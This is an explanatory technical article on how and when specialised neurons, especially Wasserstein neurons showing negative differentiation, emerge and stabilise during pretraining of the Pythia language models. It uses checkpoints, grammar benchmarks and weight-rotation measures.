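# When specialised neurons emerge and stabilise during language-model pretraining

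## What is a specialised neuron, and how can its development be observed?

A specialised neuron in a language model is a single unit of the network that a specified test identifies as having a particular function, such as telling plural subjects from singular ones. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It gets its abilities in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure works through a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really come next receive higher probability. The weights start out random and no neuron has a function at first, but some have one by the end. To see how these functions develop, researchers need copies of the model saved during pretraining and a test they can run on each copy.

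### The neuron and its activation function

Current language models are mostly transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between the positions of a text, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP block takes in a vector x, the list of numbers that represents one token in its context. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters that list may have 2,048 entries. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, write the block of an older-style model as

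y = W_down GELU(W_up x)

Each row of the matrix W_up is the input weight vector w of one neuron. The dot product of w and x is the neuron's pre-activation: large and positive when x points the same way as w, negative when it points the opposite way. The activation function, here GELU, turns this number into the neuron's output, and one column of W_down determines what that output adds to y. Newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B have a gated block:

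y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In these models, the vector that feeds the activation function is a row of W_gate, so that is where to look for the neuron, even though the models still have a matrix called W_up.

The choice of activation function matters most when the pre-activation, a, is negative. The older ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. GELU multiplies a by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a, and SiLU multiplies a by the logistic function of a, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

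| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

Under ReLU, inputs that give a neuron pre-activations of −1 and −2 both produce an output of zero, so later layers can't distinguish them by that output. The gradient is also zero, so neither input can change the neuron's weights through its output. Under GELU, the two inputs produce different outputs and can still change the weights. Kong and colleagues point out that many studies nevertheless describe a neuron by the inputs that give it high positive values, a practice that dates from when ReLU was standard. A test based on this practice could miss a neuron that distinguishes its inputs through negative values.

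### When a neuron counts as specialised

The most direct test compares responses to two sets of inputs that differ in one respect. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven open models. They fed each model correct sentences and near-copies containing an error, and recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token. They then ran a t-test on each unit, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread around them, and counted the 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values as responsive to the phenomenon. These units are entries in the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, but the method would also work for MLP neurons. When the researchers repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentences,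 between 63 and 95 per cent of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1 per cent expected from random selection.

Researchers can also look for specialised neurons by examining only the distribution of each neuron's pre-activations, ignoring what the inputs mean. Over ordinary text, many neurons have pre-activations that roughly follow a bell curve, so a neuron whose values form two peaks, or one peak with a long tail, stands out. The "Wasserstein neurons" of Kong and colleagues are those furthest from the bell curve. This test needs no grammatical labels, so it doesn't identify which kinds of input the neuron separates.

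Ablation tests whether a neuron affects the model's behaviour. Researchers remove or alter the neuron's activity while the model runs, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measure the drop in accuracy on a task or the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text). Kong and colleagues use a narrower version that sets only negative pre-activations to zero. Because ablating almost any neuron may do some damage, researchers usually compare the result with the effect of ablating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

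Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran this check by zeroing the 1 per cent of units they had selected, which lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Google's Gemma but 0.8 in DeepSeek's model, and it showed no consistent pattern across phenomena. The phenomena with the most repeatable units did not show the biggest drops. A unit's reliable response is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that unit.

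Ablation can also mislead. Removing a neuron may change nothing if another neuron carries the same information, and a large effect may partly come from feeding later layers a value they rarely received in training. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average reduces this second problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this and again found larger drops than for random units.

The tests can give different results for the same neuron, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation averages 0.4 over 500 sentences with a singular subject and 1.2 over 500 with a plural subject, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The t-value is about 12.6, so the neuron easily passes the response test. But the two bell curves overlap so much that together they form a single, slightly wide hump, so the neuron does not stand out by shape. Now suppose that a second neuron in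 the same layer carries the same signal, and the model chooses the right verb form 90 per cent of the time with or without the first neuron. The first neuron then fails the ablation test. If further training removed the duplicate signal, ablating the first neuron would lower the model's accuracy, even though that neuron's own weights and responses had not changed.

### Pythia and its checkpoints

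A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at a given training step. Developers often publish only the last one. Most research on how neurons develop therefore relies on Pythia, an open suite of models with saved checkpoints from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same English text in the same order. The text was a public collection called the Pile. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses the 1.4-billion-parameter model to study training, and *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses Pythia alongside OLMo 2, another open family with saved checkpoints.

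Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained network (step 0), steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000th step until training ended at step 143,000. The early checkpoints are close together, but the gaps widen quickly, with none saved between steps 256 and 512 or between 512 and 1,000. If a neuron changes at step 700, researchers can tell only that it changed between steps 512 and 1,000, unless they retrain the model.

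Papers report the timing in either training steps or tokens. Each Pythia step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total.

| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 25,000 | 52 billion | 17% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

Two exceptions can confuse readers. In a preliminary version of the suite, which EleutherAI replaced in March 2023, three of the model sizes processed about 4 million tokens a step, so a given step number for those models represents twice as much text. Biderman and colleagues also trained a parallel set of models, with "deduped" in their names, on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That copy has only 207 billion tokens, so training begins a second pass through it at around step 99,000.

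The learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step, also changes during the run. Most training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the rate rises. In the linear form that *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes, it rises in equal increments from a low starting value to its target. The configuration table in *Pythia* (2023) lists a warm-up of 1 per cent of the run, or 1,430 steps, so every checkpoint up to and including step 1,000 comes from this period. The rate then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Some researchers deliberately avoid the warm-up. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) starts its evaluations at step 7,000 so that the earlier checkpoints used in each evaluation also come after the warm-up.

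Any study of when neurons specialise must include that period, since it may be when the change happens. But the learning-rate schedule affects how weight changes should be interpreted. If a neuron's weights move less at step 120,000 than at step 5,000, the lower learning rate may be part of the reason. Comparing the neuron with others in its layer between the same two checkpoints helps to separate changes specific to that neuron from the effects of the schedule they all share.

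With only one run per size, the timing might also be an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the original. The new runs differ in their random seed, which determines both the initial weights and how the text is shuffled into batches. For the 160-million-parameter model, there are also a few runs in which only one of these two varies. Michaelov and Arnett (2025) wrote in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* that they knew of no other suite with several sizes, several seeds and this many early checkpoints. *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million parameters, so the timing in larger Pythia models could still be an accident of a single run.

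The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 300 in one training run has no special relation to neuron 300 in a run with a different seed. Researchers can still compare the runs by when specialised neurons appear, how many there are and which layers they are in, but to match individual neurons they need another criterion, such as similar responses to the same text.

### Measuring grammar with minimal pairs

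To relate neurons to grammar, researchers need to score the model's grammar at every checkpoint. They usually do this with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and only one of which is grammatical, such as *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. Researchers add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each sentence, and count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. The size of the difference between the two totals does not affect the score.

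Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the most common collection, *BLiMP*, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs in 12 categories of English grammar. They generated the sentences from templates with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair are equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Individual human judges agreed with the labels 88.6 per cent of the time, which is a more sensible ceiling than 100 per cent. A model that only uses statistics on sequences of up to five words reached 61.2 per cent, so a score somewhat above chance can come from familiar word sequences alone.

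Kong and colleagues also use Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), published by Marvin and Linzen in 2018, and score it the same way. It has around 350,000 pairs, built from a vocabulary of under 200 items, but covers just three kinds of dependency: number agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns such as *themselves*, and words like *ever* that need a negation or something similar before them. TSE tests a few constructions in more depth than BLiMP, which covers more of the language, so a result on one may not hold on the other.

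### Emergence and stabilisation

Emergence is the period of training in which a chosen measure of specialisation rises clearly above its starting level. Stabilisation comes later, when a given property changes little from one checkpoint to the next. Both definitions require a specified measure, and different measures can place emergence and stabilisation at different points in the same model's training.

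Michaelov and Arnett found a clear case of this in subject-verb agreement. They tested whether PolyPythias models gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Average accuracy across all sentence types hardly improved until somewhere between steps 256 and 512. For *is* and *are*, accuracy on individual sentence types changed earlier and much more sharply. At first the models favoured the more frequent *is* nearly everywhere, which is right for singular subjects and wrong for plural ones. Around steps 128 to 512, accuracy rose sharply on simple plural sentences. It fell over the same period for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in *the athlete near the bikes*, apparently because the models had become sensitive to the nearest noun. Much of this rise and fall cancels out in the average.

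Stabilisation raises the same problem. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict linguistic labels such as parts of speech from a model's internal vectors. (They use "stability" to mean small differences between seeds, not settling over time.) The probes' scores climbed steeply until around step 10,000 and then stayed level for most tasks in all but the smaller models. The angle between probes from successive checkpoints, a measure of how much the underlying representation was shifting, kept shrinking until the end of training, so the representation was still settling after the scores had levelled off.

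Neurons have more properties to choose from: the weights, a neuron's rank in its layer, whether it belongs to the top group, or the effect of ablating it. A neuron's weights can keep changing direction while its rank stays the same. In the invented example above, the neuron's weights stayed fixed while its effect changed.

The result also depends on when researchers choose the neurons. If they take the top 1 per cent at the final checkpoint and trace those back, the curve will very likely rise, because they selected neurons with high final scores. They will also miss any neuron that had the function earlier but later lost it. Choosing again at each checkpoint would catch such neurons, but the curve would no longer follow the same neurons.

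## How soon do Wasserstein neurons appear?

In the Pythia models, the neurons that finish training with the most irregular pre-activation distributions already stand out within about the first 25,000 of 143,000 steps. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they stand out within about the first 5,000. These figures are upper limits because the published curves do not show when the change begins. The curves also follow only neurons that researchers picked out at the end of training.

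### Wasserstein distance

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, introduced both the measure and the name. They were studying sparsification, a compression method that sets many of a model's weights to zero, and noticed that a few neurons in each layer have outputs that look nothing like a bell curve. (They use "neuron" for a row of any weight matrix in the MLP block, including W_down. Their training experiment uses only rows of W_up in Pythia, which are the input weight vectors of the block's hidden units.)

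To compute a neuron's Wasserstein distance, or WD, researchers run ordinary text through the model and record the dot product y = w · x for every token. Kong and colleagues use the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They subtract the mean of these values and divide by their standard deviation, so that only the shape of the distribution matters. Then they compare it with a standard Gaussian:

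WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a fraction z of the neuron's standardised outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the Gaussian. The calculation amounts to sorting the neuron's outputs and an equally large Gaussian sample, pairing them in order from smallest to largest, and averaging the gaps between pairs.

A neuron whose standardised output is −1 half the time and +1 half the time has a WD of about 0.54. The lower half of the Gaussian pairs with −1 and the upper half with +1, so the WD is the average distance between the absolute value of a Gaussian variable and 1. This equals 2∫₀^∞ |z − 1| φ(z) dz, where φ is the Gaussian density. A neuron with Gaussian outputs has a WD of 0. The table adds two more invented neurons and gives each neuron's skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and excess kurtosis (how much weight lies in rare extreme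 values, relative to a Gaussian).

| Standardised outputs | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | WD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for half the tokens, +1 for the other half | 0 | −2 | 0.54 |
| 1/3 for 90% of tokens, −3 for 10% | −2.7 | 5.1 | 0.76 |
| 0 for 99% of tokens, −10 or +10 for 1% | 0 | 97 | 0.84 |

A distribution with two peaks, a long tail on one side, or a narrow peak with a few outliers can therefore have a high WD. Real neurons have smoother distributions than these. Sawmya and colleagues report a WD of 0.050 for a randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B and 0.524 for an irregular one.

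Because of the standardisation, doubling all of a neuron's weights doesn't change its WD, so larger weights alone can't explain a rise in WD during training. Reversing the sign of every weight doesn't change it either, so a high WD doesn't show whether the irregular part of the distribution lies among positive or negative pre-activations.

Wasserstein neurons are the 1 per cent of neurons in a layer with the highest Wasserstein distance (WD). A layer of Pythia 1.4B has 8,192 neurons, so about 82 always qualify, even in the untrained network. Counting them therefore can't show when they appear, and researchers have to look at how high their WD is instead.

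### Mapping difficulty

The reason for interest in WD is that it goes together with a more meaningful property, which Sawmya and colleagues call mapping difficulty (MD). A neuron has a high MD if it sends similar inputs to very different outputs. For pairs of inputs x_i and x_j with outputs y_i and y_j,

MD = average over pairs of (|y_i − y_j| / N_y) ÷ (‖x_i − x_j‖ / N_x)

N_x is the largest distance between any two inputs in the sample, so the scaled input distances run from 0 to 1. N_y is the median distance between two outputs. Sawmya and colleagues rejected the maximum for N_y because a few extreme outputs would determine it, and the mean because the pairs of interest, which have similar inputs and distant outputs, would raise it and become somewhat harder to detect.

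Suppose N_x is 50 and N_y is 0.8. Two inputs 10 apart have a scaled distance of 0.2. If their outputs differ by 2.4, three times the median, the pair contributes 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 to the average. Two inputs 40 apart whose outputs differ by 0.8 contribute only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

A neuron computes a dot product, so the gap between two outputs equals the length of w, times the distance between the two inputs, times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and the line joining the inputs. To raise MD, w has to line up unusually well with the small differences between otherwise similar inputs. Making w longer doesn't raise MD, because N_y grows in the same proportion.

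WD and MD do not have to agree by definition, so how well WD can stand in for MD has to be measured. Sawmya and colleagues found that the two were highly correlated across the neurons of one layer in Pythia 1.4B. Kong and colleagues checked all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they listed the top 1 per cent of neurons by WD, MD, absolute skewness and absolute excess kurtosis. They then compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so each list contains 143, and the index can be converted into a number of shared neurons.

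| Lists compared | Jaccard index, lowest and highest layer | Shared neurons out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| WD and MD | 0.67 to 0.83 | 115 to 130 |
| WD and skewness | 0.24 to 0.53 | 56 to 99 |
| WD and kurtosis | 0.08 to 0.28 | 22 to 63 |
| MD and skewness | 0.20 to 0.56 | 47 to 103 |
| MD and kurtosis | 0.05 to 0.29 | 14 to 65 |

Two random lists would share one or two neurons, so WD is a good substitute for MD, though between 13 and 28 neurons on each list are missing from the other. Skewness overlaps quite a lot with both measures, as expected if many of these neurons have a long tail on one side. Kurtosis overlaps much less, so WD isn't mainly picking out neurons with a few extreme values.

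These comparisons all use finished models. A curve of WD over training shows when a neuron's distribution became irregular, but inferring when the neuron began to separate similar inputs requires a further assumption.

### Neuron 5176 and negative differentiation

Neuron 5176, in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B, is an example of such separation. Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 random tokens from WikiText-2, formed 1,000 pairs, and examined the ten with the largest output distance relative to their input distance. Most of the words in these ten pairs were grammatical words. In one pair, for example, the neuron's outputs for the preposition *for* and the determiner *the* are far apart, although the two input vectors are fairly similar.

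In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron distinguishes the two words by giving both negative values, one much further below zero than the other. Kong and colleagues call this negative differentiation.

The explanation depends on Pythia's activation function, GELU, which can pass a difference between two negative values on to later layers. ReLU would turn both values into zero. In OPT 1.3B, a Meta model that uses ReLU, Kong and colleagues found that the irregular part of the distribution lies among the positive values. This fits the explanation, although OPT and Pythia also differ in other ways.

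GELU can give different negative pre-activations nearly the same output. As the pre-activation drops below zero, the output falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near −0.75 and then rises back towards zero, so −0.5 and −1.05 both become about −0.154. Two negative pre-activations remain clearly distinct if one is low enough for GELU to map it close to zero and the other is mapped near the minimum. Neuron 5176 has a long negative tail, and many of its separated pairs have this form. The difference in output is still small, less than 0.2 for a single neuron, and ablation is needed to find out whether the model relies on it.

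Other neurons in the same layer separate other kinds of words. Neuron 1168 separates *and* from various tokens, neuron 4093 picks out past-tense verbs, and neuron 4457 separates prepositions from determiners. Neuron 4606 separates punctuation from everything else, neuron 5776 does the same for numbers, and neuron 6984 for determiners. To check that the top ten pairs weren't misleading, Kong and colleagues counted parts of speech in each neuron's top 50 pairs and found the relevant categories far more often than in WikiText-2 as a whole. Because they chose these neurons as examples, the list doesn't show what share of Wasserstein neurons have such a clear pattern.

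Negative differentiation is common in Pythia 1.4B. In each layer, Kong and colleagues took the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest MD and examined the 100 most separated of 1,000 pairs for each neuron. In every layer except the first, both values were negative in at least 30 per cent of these pairs. The share was highest in layer 2, and pairs with two positive values were rare in all layers. Negative differentiation is less common in Llama 3.1 8B, where the most separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative value, though pairs with two negative values are more frequent in early layers than in later ones.

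### The rise in WD during training

Sawmya and colleagues were the first to measure Wasserstein neurons over training, using 17 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B taken every 5,000 steps up to step 20,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. In the second MLP block, they selected the 3 per cent of neurons with the highest WD at the end of training and the 3 per cent with the lowest. They then traced the WD of both groups, and the layer average, back to the start of training.

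All the neurons began with roughly Gaussian distributions. This is expected with random weights, because the pre-activation is a sum of about 2,000 products and no input direction is especially important to the neuron yet. By step 5,000, after about 10 billion tokens, the neurons that would end up with high WD had moved far from a Gaussian. Their WD then levelled off. Sawmya and colleagues give a slightly looser figure of 10 to 20 billion tokens in the main text.

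Kong and colleagues extended this to Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They again used the second MLP block, but followed the top 1 per cent of neurons by final WD. In most models, these neurons' average WD rose sharply within 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. This is compatible with the rise found within 5,000 steps in one model, and both results show that the neurons are already distinct in roughly the first sixth of training.

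The comparison between model sizes is less clear. Kong and colleagues report that the highest WD in the layer tends to be greater in larger models, and that larger models have somewhat more neurons with a raised WD. Part of the difference in the maximum may be due to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 2,048 in the smallest of these models and 20,480 in the largest. The maximum of a sample tends to rise with its size even if the underlying distribution is the same. The relative depth of the second block also differs, since it is the second of 6 in the 70-million-parameter model and the second of 36 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

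An earlier workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit, *Input differentiation via negative computation*, reports that Wasserstein neurons are more prevalent and learned faster in larger models. The claim about prevalence only makes sense if Wasserstein neurons are those above some level of WD, because a fixed top 1 per cent is the same share of neurons in every model. A single limit of 25,000 steps for most sizes is too coarse to rank the models by speed.

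Negative differentiation also appears early. Kong and colleagues followed the high-MD neurons of layer 2 in Pythia 1.4B across checkpoints and classified their most separated pairs by sign. At the start, nearly all the pairs had one positive and one negative value. Within the first few checkpoints they analysed, pairs of two negatives became dominant, while pairs of two positives stayed rare.

The starting point follows from the shape of the distribution: if a neuron's values are spread evenly around zero, the pairs furthest apart will nearly always lie on opposite sides of zero. For pairs of two negatives to become the most common, the distribution has to change. It could develop a long negative tail, as in neuron 5176, or the whole distribution could shift downwards. If the distribution were Gaussian and centred two standard deviations below zero, about 95 per cent of randomly chosen pairs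 would consist of two negatives, but the neuron's WD would still be 0. Plotting the same proportions for ordinary neurons in the layer would help to distinguish the two changes, because a general downward shift would show up there as well.

### When does the rise begin?

Sawmya and colleagues examined the untrained network and then the checkpoint at step 5,000, so their result shows only that the rise began somewhere between those steps. EleutherAI saved 14 checkpoints of the model in that interval. Researchers could use them to find the first checkpoint at which each neuron's WD passed the halfway point between its starting and final values.

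The gap matters because other changes happen within it, including all the changes in subject-verb agreement that Michaelov and Arnett found between steps 128 and 512. The WD curves therefore don't show whether the neurons' distributions became irregular before the model started to treat singular and plural subjects differently, at the same time, or thousands of steps later.

Averaging over a group of neurons can also hide when each one changes. Suppose half the group jumps from a WD of 0.05 to 0.50 at step 1,000 and the other half makes the same jump at step 20,000. Between those steps, the average would be 0.275, as if the whole group were halfway through a gradual change. A plot of individual neurons would show the two jumps.

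A neuron's WD can also change while its weights stay fixed. The pre-activation depends on both the neuron's weights w and its input x, and the inputs to the second MLP block come from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model) and the first layer, which are also being trained. If these start to produce well-separated clusters of vectors for prepositions and determiners, a neuron whose weight vector points in a direction that separates the clusters will develop two peaks in its pre-activation distribution.

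Researchers could test this by combining the neuron's weights from one checkpoint with inputs from another. If the early weights already produced a high WD on the final model's inputs, the change would have come from upstream. The test would need care because training may also rotate or rescale the input space. Measuring how much the weights move is simpler, though it addresses a slightly different question.

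It is also unclear how far the timing extends to other layers. Sawmya and colleagues found high-WD neurons in every W_up and W_gate matrix of the finished Llama-2-7B, so a study could track such neurons at every depth. Layer 2 may not be typical, since negative differentiation in Pythia 1.4B is most common there. Later layers' inputs depend on more of the network, so their neurons could develop on a different schedule.

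### Choosing neurons by their final state

Both teams selected their neurons at the end of training and traced them back to earlier stages. This method almost guarantees a rise, so finding one is not evidence of much.

The timing of the rise in average WD is more informative. If neurons had kept changing places in the WD ranking throughout training, the final top 1 per cent would have been ordinary neurons for most of the run, and their average WD would have climbed only near the end. In Pythia 1.4B, it was high by step 5,000 and then levelled off, which the method of selection can't explain. A large part of the final group must therefore have had a high WD early on. Kong and colleagues likewise conclude that these neurons are "already set apart early in training".

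The backward curves don't show neurons that had a high WD early and then lost it. For example, 300 neurons in the layer might have had a high WD at step 5,000, with 218 of them later returning to normal and the other 82 making up the final top 1 per cent. The curve for those 82 would be the same as if they had been the only ones, even though only 27 per cent of the neurons that specialised early had stayed specialised. The layer average wouldn't reveal this either, because if each of the 218 neurons lost 0.4 of WD, the average over 8,192 neurons would fall by only about 0.01.

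To find such neurons, researchers would have to select the top 1 per cent by WD at an early checkpoint, such as step 5,000, and follow them forwards. If most were still in the top 1 per cent at step 143,000, early WD would predict a neuron's final place, which would suggest that membership of the group stabilises early. If most dropped out, that would suggest that many neurons become irregular early in training but few remain so. Repeating the selection at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 would show how early WD becomes predictive.

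A group chosen early is also biased, because some of its neurons will have been at a temporary peak or will owe their rank to the particular text used for the measurement. Its average WD will therefore probably fall afterwards even if nothing important has changed. Choosing the neurons on one half of the text and measuring their WD on the other half would remove the part of the bias that comes from the text. It would not remove the effect of temporary peaks, but comparing the selections from neighbouring checkpoints would show how common those peaks are.

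Researchers could also count the neurons above a fixed WD, say 0.3, at each checkpoint instead of following a group. In the invented case above, the count would reach at least 300 and then fall. If the neurons that specialised first were also the ones specialised at the end, it would rise and then stay level. But the count could also stay level while some neurons lost their high WD and others gained it, so researchers would need the forward curves too.

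## Do specialised neurons learn at a different rate from other neurons?

Kong and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, the weights of Wasserstein neurons (those whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve) change faster than average early in training and then settle sooner. They did not test why. The early settling may be an arithmetic consequence of the fast start rather than a separate effect.

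### The learning rate and the rate of weight change

The learning rate is a setting of the optimiser, and all neurons share it. How far a neuron's weights move also depends on the gradients that reach them. EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight at each step by roughly

−η m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Multiplying all the gradients by ten leaves m / √v the same, so a neuron with larger gradients does not automatically move further. It moves further if its gradients point in the same direction from one step to the next. A thousand steps of size η in one direction move a weight 1,000η, while a thousand steps of that size in random directions typically leave it about 32η from where it started.

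*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) uses the angle a neuron's weight vector turns at each step as the neuron's effective learning rate. The vector's direction determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and its length only scales the response.

### Turning relative to the layer

Kong and colleagues also measure turning, but over 10,000 steps at a time. For neuron i with weight vector w_i,

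D_i(t) = 1 − w_i(t) · w_i(t + 10,000) / (‖w_i(t)‖ ‖w_i(t + 10,000)‖)

R_i(t) = D_i(t) / (average of D over all neurons in the layer)

The fraction in the first line is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so D is 0 if the direction has not changed and 1 if the vectors are at right angles. An R of 1 means the neuron turned as much as the layer average.

They computed R for the same neurons whose Wasserstein distance (WD) they had traced, the final top 1 per cent in the second MLP block of each model. These neurons changed more than average early in training, then had a period of relative consolidation. In the paper's words, they "start and stop learning faster" than other neurons.

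Suppose a neuron has a D of 0.20 in an early interval, when the layer average is 0.10, so its R is 2.0. In a later interval its D is 0.005 and the average is 0.01, so its R is 0.5. The neuron is still changing in the later interval, since a D of 0.005 is a turn of nearly 6 degrees.

R also exaggerates differences in angle. The early D of 0.20 is a turn of 37 degrees, and a neuron at the layer average turned 26 degrees, so the ratio of the angles is 1.4, while R is 2.0. For small angles, D is proportional to the square of the angle, so a neuron with an R of 0.5 turned about 0.7 times as far as one at the layer average.

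### What the ratio leaves out

D does not measure changes in a weight vector's length, but its value depends on that length because the same update turns a short vector more than a long one. For example, an update of length 0.5 at right angles to the weight vector gives a D of 0.106 if the vector has length 1, and 0.030 if it has length 2.

If a neuron's weights change a lot early in training, its weight vector may therefore rotate less later, even if its updates are as large as other neurons'. In this invented example, all updates are at right angles to the weight vector.

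| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Length at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Length of first update | 2 | 1 |
| D in the first interval | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Length after the first update | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| Length of second update | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D in the second interval | 0.024 | 0.057 |

If most of the layer behaves like neuron B, neuron A's R falls from about 1.9 to about 0.4. Neuron A then appears to start and stop learning faster, even though its second update was exactly as large as B's.

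Length is less likely to explain the fast start. The initial weights in a layer come from the same random distribution, and with 2,048 weights per neuron, the starting lengths differ by only a per cent or two. Plotting the neurons' lengths beside R would show how much of the later slowdown is due to the neurons growing longer.

Dividing by the layer average removes the effect of the shared learning-rate schedule, but it also hides the absolute size of the change. A neuron could have an R of 2 because its D is 0.20 and the layer average is 0.10, or because the two values are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The average also may not describe a typical neuron. If a tenth of the layer has a D of 0.05 and the rest have a D of 0.005, the average is 0.0095, and an ordinary neuron has an R of 0.53. A Wasserstein neuron with an R of 0.5 would then be typical of the layer. Its percentile within the layer would be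 easier to interpret.

The earliest interval is the hardest to interpret. In most of the models, the neurons' WD rises sharply within the first 25,000 steps, which span only two or three intervals, and the first of these also contains the whole learning-rate warm-up. Within an interval, the measurement can't distinguish a neuron that did all its turning in 1,000 steps from one that turned steadily. R also has a ceiling. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a neuron that has lost all trace of its initial direction has a D of about 1. If the layer average is 0.6, that neuron's R is only about 1.7. Repeating the measurement on more closely spaced checkpoints would help with both problems.

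Choosing neurons by their final WD also favours those that turned somewhat, because a neuron that hardly moves from its random starting weights is unlikely to finish in the top 1 per cent. But this selection effect does not explain why the chosen neurons turned early.

A loading error can also look like stabilisation. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) describes a pipeline that loaded the final Pythia-2.8B model for all eight checkpoints. The only sign of the error was a suspiciously flat curve. In a study of absolute weight change, the same error would make the model seem perfectly stable. Checking that the weights differ between files would catch it.

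### How Pythia's weights move in general

The layer average also changes over this period. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a post by an AI safety company, tracked the weights of Pythia models at every 1,000th step. The values in the MLP matrices start out with a Gaussian distribution. Within a few thousand steps the distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and its shape appears stable by about step 20,000. In the attention blocks, the distributions for the query, key and value matrices change shape later, at around step 20,000, while the output matrix's values stay close to Gaussian throughout.

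The overall size of the MLP weights rises quickly, peaks between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declines, though in the largest model it mostly levels off. The weights' distance from their initial values follows a similar curve. The post predates the current version of the suite, so for some model sizes, each step it reports may cover twice as much text as a step in the current version.

Kong and colleagues' early period therefore falls when the whole layer is changing quickly and its weight vectors are growing. R cancels the growth that all neurons share, but not any difference in growth between Wasserstein neurons and the rest.

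Conjecture's histograms pool every weight in a matrix, so they can't show which neurons produce the heavy tails. A few neurons might have large weights throughout, or every neuron might have a few large weights. Individual weights can also keep changing while the histogram stays the same. Conjecture also tracked the matrices' leading singular vectors, which are the main directions in which the matrices act on their input, and described each vector by the tokens most associated with it. These descriptions matched the final ones only late in training. Conjecture notes that the representations may have been drifting, or that singular vectors may be a poor guide to them.

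### Do individual neurons normally turn at different speeds?

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, tends to even out the speed at which neurons turn. Updates lengthen a weight vector while decay shortens it, so in Kosson and colleagues' analysis the length approaches a balance. For AdamW, the version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the gradient, the balance is at

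length ≈ √(ηC / 2λ)

with C the number of weights in the vector and λ the strength of the decay. The average turn per step at that point depends on η, λ and the momentum setting, but not on the size of the gradients. All neurons in a layer should then turn equally fast. Before that, a vector shorter than its balance length turns faster than it will later, and a longer one turns more slowly.

The balance may take a long time to reach. The squared length gets most of the way there in about 1 / (2ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If η is 0.0002, that is 25,000 steps when λ is 0.1 and 250,000 when λ is 0.01. A run as long as Pythia's would end before 250,000 steps.

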